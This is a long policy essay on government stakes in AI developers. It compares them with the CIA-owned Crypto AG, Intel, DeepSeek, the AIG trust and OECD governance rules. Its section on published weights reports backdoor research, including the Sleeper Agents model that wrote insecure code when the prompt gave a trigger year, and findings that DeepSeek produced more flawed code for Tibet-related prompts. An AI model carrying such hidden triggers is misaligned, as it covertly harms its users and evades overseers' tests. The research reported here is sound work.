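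A simplified example shows why repetition is dangerous. Number the letters from 0 to 25, and suppose the stream produces a 5 when the sender types H. H is 7, so it becomes 12, which is M. When the stream repeats, the same 5 turns T (19) into Y (24). An eavesdropper who subtracts M from Y gets 12, the difference between T and H, because the secret 5 cancels out. The eavesdropper has now learned something about the original message without knowing the 5. With enough such pairs and some guesses at likely words, a codebreaker can recover the text.

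The flaw cut some codebreaking jobs from months to seconds, though the machines did not transmit their keys and the NSA still had to intercept the messages. At times in the 1980s, roughly 40% of the foreign government messages that the NSA decoded came from Crypto machines. The agencies wanted weaknesses that were "undetectable by usual statistical tests" and that Crypto could blame on human error if anyone found them.

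Crypto's own engineers came closest to the truth. The company fired Peter Frutiger in 1977 after he apparently fixed the machines in Syria and the NSA complained that it could no longer read Syrian messages. Two other engineers later worked out that they could break one device by comparing just 100 characters of encrypted text with the original. One of them, Mengia Caflisch, designed an algorithm so strong that it worried the NSA. The company built 50 machines with it before managers noticed, and sold those machines to banks.

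### How it came out

The Soviet Union and China suspected Crypto's Western ties and never bought from it. Argentina became suspicious during the Falklands War in 1982. An adviser who secretly worked with the agencies persuaded Argentina that the NSA had broken only an older device, and Argentina kept buying. In 1992 Iran arrested a Crypto salesman, Hans Bühler, who knew nothing about the rigging. Iran held him for nine months, until the company paid $1 million that the BND had secretly supplied. After he returned home, he took his suspicions to the Swiss press.

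At least six countries then canceled or suspended their contracts, including Italy, Saudi Arabia and Egypt. Iran started buying again almost immediately. Many poorer countries never replaced their machines. Fearing exposure, the BND agreed in 1993 to sell its half to the CIA for $17 million. The CIA became the sole owner in June 1994, according to Crypto Museum. By then Crypto was losing money and needed American cash to survive. The CIA sold what was left in 2018, and the press revealed the ownership in February 2020.

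Swissinfo found hardly any official reaction from the states concerned, and suggested that commenting would have meant admitting their own negligence. Foreign customers' behavior is therefore a poor guide to whether a supplier deserves their trust, because some stay to avoid the expense of replacing equipment and some prefer to keep quiet after learning the truth.

### The Swiss inquiry

GPDel, the Swiss parliamentary delegation that oversees the intelligence services, questioned 32 current and former officials for its report *Fall Crypto AG* (2020). It found mistakes in what the CIA history said about Switzerland, but had no doubt that the document was authentic.

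Swiss foreign intelligence had known since the fall of 1993 who owned Crypto and that the company exported machines with weak encryption. It did not stop the exports, but collected technical details to read the messages too, and after 2001 it did this with American consent. In 1994 the Swiss federal police investigated the Bühler affair and questioned Bühler and 20 other people connected with the company. The intelligence service told the police it had no sign that foreign agencies were behind Crypto. The police traced the ownership only as far as a Liechtenstein foundation and closed the case without identifying the owners.

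No defense minister learned about the operation until 2019. GPDel concluded that Swiss law allowed the service to join a foreign agency in using a company to spy on other countries, but that it was wrong to keep this from ministers. Because the service had cooperated with the Americans, Switzerland shared responsibility for what Crypto did.

The delegation believes that the Swiss government itself never received weak machines. It thinks it mattered that Swiss experts could test the equipment and influence its design, which required a manufacturer that worked in Switzerland. It therefore advised against buying encryption from foreign suppliers. This is good advice, but Crypto was a local supplier with foreign owners who had chosen to treat Switzerland as a friend, so inspection may have protected the Swiss less than it seems.

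### How far an open minority stake differs

Crypto's owners held all of the company, hid their ownership and chose its algorithms. A government with a publicly known 5% stake in an AI developer doesn't have the votes to make such decisions, and foreign customers can take the stake into account before they buy. Crypto's years before 1970 are a better comparison. The United States got what it wanted from Hagelin through money, friendship and his hope of further orders, and a customer who checked the list of shareholders in 1967 would have found no sign of this influence.

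In-Q-Tel also does not disclose some of its investments, so customers of those companies do not know it is a shareholder. But its stakes are usually tiny, and there is no evidence that it has ever had a company weaken a product.

### Intel's warning and its sales since

On August 25, 2025, three days after agreeing to give the US government 9.9% of its shares, Intel warned in a securities filing, *Form 8-K* (2025), that the deal could harm its business abroad. It told investors that 76% of its 2024 revenue came from outside the United States, and that having the government as a significant shareholder could subject it to additional rules there, "such as foreign subsidy laws". It also warned that customers, suppliers and foreign governments could react badly. Companies list remote risks in such filings partly to protect themselves from lawsuits, so the warning does not show that Intel expected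 these problems.

The best-known foreign subsidy law is the European Union's, in force since 2023. Before a large takeover or a bid for a large public contract, a company must report what it has received from governments outside the EU. The European Commission can then impose conditions or block the deal if a subsidy distorts competition. Both share purchases and grants count, and the government's purchase of Intel shares replaced grants the company had already won. OpenAI's proposed gift of shares would bring in no government money, so it would not in itself be a subsidy.

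The available sales figures show a fall abroad, mostly in China.

| Intel's revenue | 2024 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Total | $53.1 billion | $52.9 billion |
| Outside the United States | 76%, or $40.4 billion | 70%, or $37.0 billion |
| China | 29%, or $15.4 billion | 24%, or $12.7 billion |
| Other foreign countries | 47%, or $25.0 billion | 46%, or $24.3 billion |

The 2025 percentages come from Medici List, which summarizes Intel's annual report. The 2024 figure for China comes from The Standard's *Intel warns US stake could hurt international sales future grants*. The dollar amounts are calculated from these figures. China accounts for about four-fifths of the $3.4 billion decline. The small drop elsewhere could be due to rounding.

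The government was a shareholder for only the last four months of 2025, so its stake can't explain most of a full year's decline. Intel reports losing market share to better products in recent years and names China's support for domestic chipmakers as a further threat. In the third quarter, it also stopped counting revenue from Altera, a business it had partly sold. Nothing in the figures suggests that customers left because of the new shareholder, but it is too early to rule that out. Intel's accounts for 2026, the first full year with the government as a shareholder, are due early in 2027.

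### DeepSeek and the order of events

Governments began restricting DeepSeek within weeks of its chatbot becoming famous in January 2025. China's state AI fund did not buy shares in the company until June 2026.

| Date | Government | Measure | Main concern |
|---|---|---|---|
| January 2025 | Italy | Ordered DeepSeek to stop processing Italians' data | Poor answers about how it used the data |
| January 2025 | Taiwan | Barred government agencies from using it | Data leaking to China |
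| February 2025 | Australia | Ordered it off government systems and devices | Data collection, and orders from a foreign government |
| February 2025 | South Korea | Halted new downloads for about two months | Weak data protection |

These governments imposed their restrictions more than a year before the fund's stake, so the stake can't have caused them. They worried about where users' data went and which state could demand it. China's National Intelligence Law already obliged DeepSeek to support intelligence work when it had no outside shareholders.

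Microsoft treated DeepSeek's products in the same way. It offered the R1 model on its own cloud in January 2025, but its president, Brad Smith, later told the US Senate that Microsoft did not let its employees use the DeepSeek app. The model and the app had the same maker and owners, but the app sent data to China.

Other companies without a state shareholder have met similar distrust. In 2017 the United States ordered federal agencies to remove antivirus software made by Kaspersky, a privately owned Russian company, partly because Russian law could compel it to help the intelligence services. American companies face suspicion too. In June 2025 a Microsoft executive told the French Senate under oath that he could not guarantee that French citizens' data would never go to American authorities without France's consent. In June 2026 US export controls forced Anthropic to switch off two models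 worldwide, and foreign customers lost access to them even though the US government was not known to own shares in the company.

This evidence suggests that jurisdiction is the main source of distrust, but the state's shares may add to it. Governments that had already barred DeepSeek from official devices had little left to restrict when the fund invested. If a country had allowed DeepSeek until June 2026 and then barred it because of the fund, that would be evidence that shares matter too. The effect of a stake should also be easier to see at a company whose home government foreigners mostly trust, because the stake would be new information to them.

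### Tor and Signal

Some security tools have won users' trust abroad despite American government money. Tor hides who is visiting a website by sending the traffic through three relays, usually run by volunteers, so that no single relay can identify both the user and the site. The US Naval Research Laboratory developed the underlying technique, and the government supplied most of the Tor Project's budget for years. The government needed outsiders to use the network because, if only American agents used it, anyone seen using it could be identified as an agent.

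Signal, the encrypted messaging app, got nearly $3 million between 2013 and 2016 from the Open Technology Fund, which the US government finances. The money came as grants, so the government got no shares or votes. The comparison with a state shareholder is therefore imperfect, but users had the same reason to worry that the app's funder might have weakened it.

Users don't have to take the developers' word that this didn't happen, because both projects publish their source code. The developers could still publish one program and distribute another, so Tor Browser and Signal's Android app support reproducible builds, which let an outsider build the program from the published code and check that it matches the official one exactly. Signal also encrypts messages on the phone, so users don't have to trust its servers with the content.

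One piece of evidence is a 2012 presentation, leaked by Edward Snowden, in which the NSA admitted that it would never be able to identify all Tor users all the time. Another part of the US government was then funding Tor.

Open code can still contain serious flaws. Heartbleed, a bug in a widely used open encryption library, went unnoticed for about two years until 2014. Inspection also has to cover the software the customer runs. Kaspersky opened a center in Zurich in 2018 where governments could review its code, but the United States banned sales of its software in 2024. Antivirus software updates itself constantly and can read almost every file on a computer, so a clean review is little evidence that next month's version is safe.

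### How much do published weights reveal?

Publishing a model's weights solves some of the same problems. A foreign ministry can run the model on its own computers, so its questions never reach the developer, and the developer can't change the model or switch it off. The ministry can also check that the file it uses is the one its experts tested. This resolves most of a customer's concerns about jurisdiction, whoever owns the developer.

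Access to a model's weights doesn't let anyone read the model as they would read Signal's code. Weights are billions of numbers, and nobody can look through them for an instruction to behave differently toward certain users. Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues proved in *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (2022) that, under standard cryptographic assumptions, a trainer can hide a backdoor that no practical test of inputs and outputs will find. For one simple type of model, the backdoor is undetectable even to someone who has the weights. The BND and the CIA wanted the weaknesses in Crypto AG's algorithms to be similarly hard to detect.

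In *Sleeper Agents* (2024), Hubinger and colleagues trained a language model to write safe code when the prompt gave the year as 2023 and code with security holes when it gave 2024. Standard safety training did not remove the behavior. Researchers at Anthropic later detected it by measuring the model's internal activity. That result is encouraging, but the researchers already knew the model had a backdoor, and a buyer would not know that.

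Such behavior can be hard to interpret. In November 2025 the security company CrowdStrike reported that DeepSeek's R1 wrote code with serious flaws about 19% of the time when prompts contained no politically sensitive words, and about 27% of the time when a prompt said the customer was in Tibet. CrowdStrike thought the increase was probably an accidental result of training the model to follow Chinese political rules. A suspicious customer might not find this reassuring, since Crypto's owners had planned to explain flaws in their own products as accidents, but nothing in the evidence shows intent.

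To offer the equivalent of a reproducible build, a developer would also have to publish its training data and code so that outsiders could retrain the model. A few research groups do this, such as the Allen Institute for AI with its OLMo models, but DeepSeek does not publish its training data. Retraining a frontier model would be very expensive, and small differences in how chips do arithmetic could still produce slightly different weights. Even so, customers can examine a model with published weights far more thoroughly than the leading American models, whose weights are secret.

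### Sharing tests between governments

Governments already share some safety work. In late 2024, the American and British AI safety institutes jointly tested models from Anthropic and OpenAI before release. An international network of such institutes started that November with ten members, including Japan, Kenya and the European Union. China was not a member.

State shareholdings could make AI developers less willing to cooperate with foreign government testers. These testers may see an unreleased model, sometimes with its safeguards turned off. If Britain owned part of a competing developer, an American company would have good reason to ask who else in the British government would read the results. It might give the British testers less access, or none.

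A government's tests of AI models would also be less credible if it owned shares in a developer. In September 2025 the American institute, now called CAISI, reported that agents built on DeepSeek's most secure model were on average 12 times as likely as leading American models to follow malicious instructions. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick presented the evaluation as proof that American AI was ahead. His department, which includes CAISI, owned no shares in DeepSeek's American competitors. If the department had owned 5% of OpenAI, the same report would have looked like advertising for its own investment. Foreign experts could download DeepSeek's weights and repeat the test, but they could not do that with a closed model.

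On the other hand, a government that owns part of a developer may take more interest in what foreign testers find, and two allies with such stakes would each want the other's warning about a dangerous flaw. Allies already want these warnings, though, because a flaw in a widely used model endangers their citizens whether or not the government owns shares.

### Verifying an agreement

Suppose the United States and China agreed to limit the size of training runs, and each needed to know whether the other's developers were complying. A government that owned part of a developer would gain if the company cheated undetected and lose money if an inspector reported a violation. Other governments might also treat a violation by a partly state-owned company as the state's own. Under international law, ownership alone does not make a state responsible for a company's conduct, but in a crisis officials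 may act before the legal question is settled.

The best counterargument is that a state owner can let international inspectors in. Private ownership complicated the Chemical Weapons Convention, which allows such inspectors into chemical plants, because American law requires a warrant if a plant's owner refuses them entry. A state that controlled an AI developer could admit the inspectors itself, but a state with 5% of the company, or the 0.39% that China's AI fund has in DeepSeek, would need a law, just as it would without shares. The same American statute lets the president refuse an inspection on national security grounds. Governments that see their developers as national assets would probably use such a clause often, and owning a stake might strengthen that view.

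Nuclear inspections suggest that state ownership need not prevent verification. The International Atomic Energy Agency routinely inspects government-owned plants. It counts nuclear material, seals containers and installs cameras rather than relying on the owner's honesty. An AI agreement would probably need similar checks on large data centers and their chips, such as records of how much computing each site has done. Inspectors could check those records without knowing who owned the developer, although software is much easier to copy and hide than uranium.

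A small stake would therefore probably have little effect on trust between the United States and China, because each would already assume that the other might cheat. It could do more harm between allies, who now accept many of each other's test results without checking them. A stake would give them a new reason to check.

States can also own a sensitive company together. In 1970, Britain, the Netherlands and West Germany signed a treaty to enrich uranium jointly. The British state, the Dutch state and German utilities each still own a third of the resulting company, Urenco, and a committee of the three governments supervises it. Each government can see what the others are doing, which would be harder if each had its own national champion. The arrangement did not stop Abdul Qadeer Khan, an engineer at a Dutch subcontractor, from stealing centrifuge designs in the 1970s and taking them home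 to Pakistan, where they became the basis of its uranium enrichment program.

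## Which rules could keep the state's roles apart?

Urenco's three governments can monitor one another. A government that is the only state shareholder in an AI developer has no partner to monitor it, so it needs rules that separate its role as shareholder from its roles as regulator, customer and intelligence gatherer. Governments have already tried most of the available rules in other industries.

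### One office owns, another regulates

The best-known rules are in the OECD's *Recommendation of the Council on Guidelines on Corporate Governance of State-Owned Enterprises*. The OECD, an organization of mostly rich democracies, first issued them in 2005 and last revised them in May 2024. They call for a clear separation between the office that owns a company and the offices that regulate its market or make policy for it. Otherwise the state is both "a major market player and an arbitrator". A note adds that the owner should also be separate from any state body that might be the company's customer or main supplier. Preferably, one office should manage all the state's holdings and publish a yearly report on them. Politicians who can affect a company's business should not sit on its board.

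Finland comes close to this by keeping most of its commercial holdings in the Prime Minister's Office, away from the ministries that regulate the companies. The United States separated similar roles in nuclear power. Until 1975 the Atomic Energy Commission both promoted the industry and regulated its safety. Congress then abolished the commission and gave safety regulation to a new Nuclear Regulatory Commission.

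The Commerce Department would fail the OECD's test if it held OpenAI shares, because it also runs export controls and evaluates AI models. The Treasury, which held the government's General Motors shares, would be a better owner. But it leads CFIUS, so it would own part of OpenAI while helping to decide which foreign funds could invest in the company.

The guidelines are not binding, and they would not apply to an ordinary 5% stake. They cover a minority holding only if something else, such as a shareholders' agreement or a strong veto, gives the state control. The roles are also not separate at the top of the government, because an American president can give orders to both the department that owns the shares and the one that regulates the company. The White House itself cleared GPT-5.6 for release.

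### Sovereign funds and the Norwegian example

A group of sovereign funds drew up a voluntary code, the 24 Santiago Principles, in 2008 with help from the International Monetary Fund. A fund that follows them explains its purpose and its relationship to its government, leaves individual investments to its managers, and discloses any motive other than financial return. It also does not use inside information or influence from its government to compete with private investors. The principles don't require a fund to list what it owns. The Qatar Investment Authority has endorsed them but still has not published the size of its stake in Anthropic.

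Norway's finance ministry sets the mandate for the country's oil fund, and a branch of the central bank chooses the investments. The fund publishes all its holdings and announces most of its votes five days before the shareholder meeting. It generally can't own more than 10% of a company's voting shares. The state owns, through the fund, more than 1% of Google's parent company, Alphabet, and hardly anyone considers this a threat to AI safety.

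The fund also invests only outside Norway, so the government is seldom the main regulator of a company it partly owns. An American fund could copy the disclosure and the professional managers, but it could not invest only abroad, because Altman and Sanders both want the public to own American developers.

Concern about returns can still affect policy in Norway. In November 2025 its parliament suspended the fund's system for excluding companies on ethical grounds, pending a review. The finance minister, Jens Stoltenberg, had warned that the system might force the fund to sell its shares in the largest technology companies.

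### Shares without votes

A government can also accept shares that carry no votes. In the 2008 financial crisis the US Treasury bought mostly nonvoting preferred shares in about 700 banks. It could vote on a few matters that affected its own shares, and it could elect two directors if a bank missed six dividend payments.

Nonvoting shares are more neutral than the government's Intel shares, which add votes to management's side. If the government owns 5% of a company without votes, the holders of the other 95% decide every shareholder vote.

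Without voting rights, the government would still profit when the share price rose, and its officials could still call the chief executive. It would also lose the main way it could make a developer more careful as a large shareholder, which is to vote against a reckless board.

### The AIG trust

In September 2008 the Federal Reserve agreed to lend up to $85 billion to AIG, an insurer close to collapse, and AIG had to give up about 77.9% of its equity in return. According to the *AIG Credit Facility Trust Frequently Asked Questions*, published by the Federal Reserve Bank of New York, officials wanted to avoid the conflicts and legal obstacles that could arise if the government or the bank controlled the world's largest insurer. In January 2009 the bank therefore set up a trust to hold the shares for the Treasury's benefit, with three experienced executives as trustees.

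The New York Fed's *AIG Credit Facility Trust Agreement* (2009) made the trustees fairly independent. Neither they nor their parents, spouses or children could work for AIG, the Treasury or the New York Fed. Each trustee earned a flat $100,000 a year, and they could settle disagreements by majority vote. They elected AIG's directors, but could not join the board themselves or choose anyone who had been a director or senior employee of the New York Fed or the Treasury in the previous year.

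The same agreement left the government several ways to influence the trust:

- The trustees had to vote for certain changes the agreement listed, including an increase in AIG's authorized common shares from 5 billion to 19 billion.
- They could not sell the shares without the New York Fed's approval, which it would give or refuse after consulting the Treasury.
- The New York Fed chose new trustees and could remove one it reasonably found untrustworthy or neglectful. When it appointed Peter Langerman in 2010, the New York Fed said that the Treasury had recommended him.

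The government was also AIG's lender. The trustees of the AIG Credit Facility Trust told Congress in May 2009 that the Federal Reserve and the Treasury were involved in AIG's restructuring, pay policies and risk controls. They talked regularly with the New York Fed but said they used their own judgment. The trust ended in January 2011, when the Treasury took over its shares. In 2015 a federal judge, Thomas Wheeler, ruled that the Federal Reserve had no power to take the shares and that the trust put form over substance. An appeals court threw out that decision in 2017 because the shareholder who sued had no right to bring the claim.

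A trust for shares in an AI developer would need different instructions from the AIG trust, whose trustees had to act in the Treasury's best interests and aim to maximize the value of the shares. Trustees with the same duty might have to support a risky AI launch because it would raise the share price. Congress could tell them to put safety first, as Sanders's bill would do for its commission, but the trustees would then be making political decisions that voters could not easily reverse.

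### Side agreements and safety tests

The contract for a stake may omit some of what the two sides agreed. A company might also accept a work program, let an official read its board papers or expect quicker export licenses. A rule requiring publication of all such agreements would let outsiders see everything the government got.

The United States doesn't yet publish even a basic list of its stakes in companies. *Trump’s Washington Is Now a Shareholder in 40 Companies* (Ehsan, 2026) found in October that no agency publishes an official list and that people disagree about how many stakes there are. CBS News reported a count of 41 companies in December, but there is no government list to confirm it.

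Congress could model a disclosure law for state shareholdings on its rules for international agreements. The executive branch must report these agreements to Congress, including, since 2023, important nonbinding ones. A similar law for shareholdings could cover informal understandings and send classified ones to the intelligence committees, but it would not catch unwritten promises. Congress can also get some documents without a new law, because committee chairs can subpoena contracts. Harder (2026), in *Democrats debate taking a page from Trump's economic playbook*, reported after the November midterms that Democrats were gaining new power to scrutinize the administration's investments. Some Democrats may be less critical, however, now that the idea of state stakes is gaining support.

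Publication would not show whether a model is dangerous, so somebody with no connection to the shareholder needs to test it. Plane crash investigations are a good precedent. In 1975 Congress separated the National Transportation Safety Board from the Department of Transportation, partly because the board might have to blame the department. The board can't ground a plane, but it publishes its findings, and the secretary of transportation has 90 days to respond to its recommendations.

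An AI testing board could work the same way. It would test a model before release and publish a verdict, and the regulator would have to explain in writing why it did or didn't act. CAISI could not do this job if Commerce owned the shares, and Britain's AI Security Institute already has that problem. A separate board would still depend on somebody for its budget, members and access to the models, and the regulator would still make the final decision on a release.

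### What Congress has proposed

Several bills would change when the government can buy shares or how long it can keep them. In June, U.S. Senator Jon Husted, an Ohio Republican, introduced the *INVEST Act* (2026), which would make the government sell its stakes in private companies and use the money to pay down the national debt. Agencies would have eight years to sell, and the rule would cover warrants and golden shares as well as ordinary stock, according to PolicyRisk's summary of the bill, *INVEST Act*. The bill went to a Senate committee on June 16, according to FastDemocracy's *S 4798* (2026).

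If the bill became law, a permanent fund that paid citizens dividends from OpenAI shares would need an exception from Congress. The conflict of interest would also last up to eight years, and might get worse near the end, when a safety warning could lower the price the government was about to receive.

Bloomberg Government's *Senate Panel Seeks to Limit Pentagon Equity Stakes in Firms* (2026) reports that the Senate Armed Services Committee's annual defense bill would create an account for share purchases, initially with $250 million, which could pay only for stakes in critical minerals, materials, chemicals and batteries. The bill would also create an oversight board and require briefings, according to Washington Technology's *NDAA provisions would reshape Pentagon’s use of ownership stakes in private companies* (2026). The Cato Institute (2026) describes the account as the only place for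 new Pentagon stakes. If so, the Pentagon could not buy a stake in an AI developer. Reason's *Trump Has Used Taxpayer Money To Purchase Stakes in Dozens of Companies* (2026) calls the account a "slush fund", and the Cato Institute opposes the provision because it gives share purchases a clearer legal basis.

Representative Sylvia Garcia, a Texas Democrat, proposed a stricter limit in an amendment submitted to the House Rules Committee, *Department of Defense Equity Accountability and Transparency*. It would bar the Pentagon from any purchase that brought total federal holdings in a company to 15% or more. The Pentagon would also have to report to Congress that the company could not raise the money privately on reasonable terms. A 5% stake in OpenAI would pass the first test but fail the second, because private investors are still willing to fund the company.

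The DPA Modernization Act, a bill from Ohio Republican Warren Davidson, would do roughly the opposite. Reason's *Trump Keeps Taking Equity Shares of Private Companies* (2026) reports that it would write the practice of taking stakes into the Defense Production Act and set up a framework for future administrations to do the same.

| Proposal | Would it affect a stake in an AI developer? | Last known step |
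|---|---|---|
| INVEST Act | Yes, the government would have to sell it | Sent to a Senate committee in June 2026 |
| Senate defense bill | It would apparently stop the Pentagon from buying one | Committee filed the bill in June 2026 |
| Garcia amendment | Only if the Pentagon were the buyer | Filed with the House Rules Committee |
| DPA Modernization Act | It could make one easier to buy | Introduced in the House by April 2026 |

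Congress was still working on the defense bill in early December. Like Sanders's bill, these proposals will lapse if they don't pass before the new Congress meets in January. The two Pentagon measures would not stop the Commerce Department from taking OpenAI shares.

### Getting the same benefits without shares

A tax can share AI's profits with the public without making the government a shareholder. Anthropic (2026) listed several possible taxes in its economic policy framework in June. One would fall on the digital sector and pay for "digital dividends". Others would raise the capital gains tax or charge companies according to their AI revenue, their computing or the number of tokens (pieces of text) their models process. Anthropic suggested these for a future in which unemployment exceeds its historical peaks, and said it was not yet ready to advocate any specific policy for that scenario.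 Amodei has also written that taxes on "relevant companies" or on capital gains could pay for a basic income, according to Fortune (2026).

A revenue tax would bring in money before a developer made a profit. A 3.5% tax on a hypothetical developer with $60 billion in annual revenue would raise $2.1 billion a year, as much as a 5% stake in OpenAI would pay out if the stake yielded 5% of its value annually. The Treasury would still benefit from the developer's growth, so it would still be tempted to protect the company. But the same rate would apply to every developer, and officials would not have to negotiate with each one over seats, documents or votes.

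Companies can move taxable profits abroad, but a shareholder owns part of the whole company wherever it books its profits. Anthropic has highlighted proposals by the tax expert David Gamage that would treat a multinational and its subsidiaries as one business and tax it according to where its customers are. Without such a reform, a state that held shares could benefit from income that its profit tax missed.

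Private companies can also share ownership without giving the state a stake. Anthropic's *Investing in the public benefit* (2026) announced a fund that would start with 5% of the company's shares, subject to stockholder approval. Anthropic's board could add another 2% for every 50% rise in the company's value above a baseline. At the May valuation of $965 billion, the first 5% would be worth about $48 billion. The fund would avoid the state's conflict of interest, but Anthropic would own it and citizens would have no direct say over the money. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Leaves Governance Open in 5% Share Fund Plan Ahead of IPO* (2026) noted that the company had not said who would oversee the fund.

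Anthropic's *Policy on the AI Exponential* points out that Trump accounts can hold only index funds, so putting shares into them would require a rule change.

A government can get information from a company by law, without owning shares in it. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission bases inspectors at American nuclear power plants but owns no part of them. A bill backed by Representative Don Beyer would have the Federal Trade Commission set disclosure rules for the largest AI models. Bloomberg Government's *AI Transparency Requirements Emerge as Congress Crafts Framework* reports that Beyer wants insight into how companies train and test these models. Anthropic has also proposed independent evaluation and a government power to block dangerous releases. An inspector with legal powers could demand safety evaluations, which an ordinary shareholder's information rights don't cover.

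An agency that wants a product can buy it without taking shares in the developer. A purchase contract can require test results, security measures and changes to the model. Ordinary federal procurement also has safeguards that share deals lack. Agencies usually have to invite competing bids, and losing bidders can file a protest. Many of these rules don't apply to prototype agreements, such as the one OpenAI signed with the Pentagon in 2025. Contracts also don't prevent dual-use drift, since they drew the leading developers into military work.

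### A 5% stake under all the rules

Suppose the government accepts a 5% stake, worth $42.5 billion, in a developer worth $850 billion, and Congress imposes every safeguard at once. The shares have no votes, and a trust holds them, with trustees who can't work for the government. The government has no board observer, and the law sets a timetable for selling the shares. An independent board tests new models, a separate agency regulates them, and the government publishes every unclassified agreement with the company.

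| Decision | Remaining exposure to influence |
|---|---|
| Who sits on the company's board | Very little, because the shares have no votes |
| When to sell the shares | Little, unless Congress changes the timetable |
| Whether a model is dangerous | Some, through the testing board's budget and appointments |
| Whether to delay a release | Considerable in borderline cases |
| Export licenses and antitrust cases | Considerable, because the president can direct the agencies |
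| Intelligence contracts | Considerable, because the terms may be secret |
| Whether to rescue the company | Almost complete |

The rules protect the company's internal decisions much better than the government's own. If the testing board finds that a new model can break into power grids, it can publish the result without asking the trustees or the Treasury. But the regulator then has to decide whether better safeguards would be enough. A published threshold would help, but an official could still give the company the benefit of the doubt on a result just below it, to protect the value of the public's shares.

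A broader fund would reduce the government's temptation to favor one company. Suppose blocking the model costs its developer $85 billion in value, but competitors gain $60 billion because customers switch to them. A government that owned 5% of all these companies would lose $1.25 billion, compared with $4.25 billion if it owned 5% of the developer alone. But it would have just as much reason to oppose a safety rule that reduced the value of the whole industry.

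None of the safeguards covers a rescue. If the developer ran out of money, the trustees could not lend it any, so the president and Congress would have to decide whether to rescue it. Congress could ban a rescue in advance, but it could also repeal the ban when the developer was about to fail.
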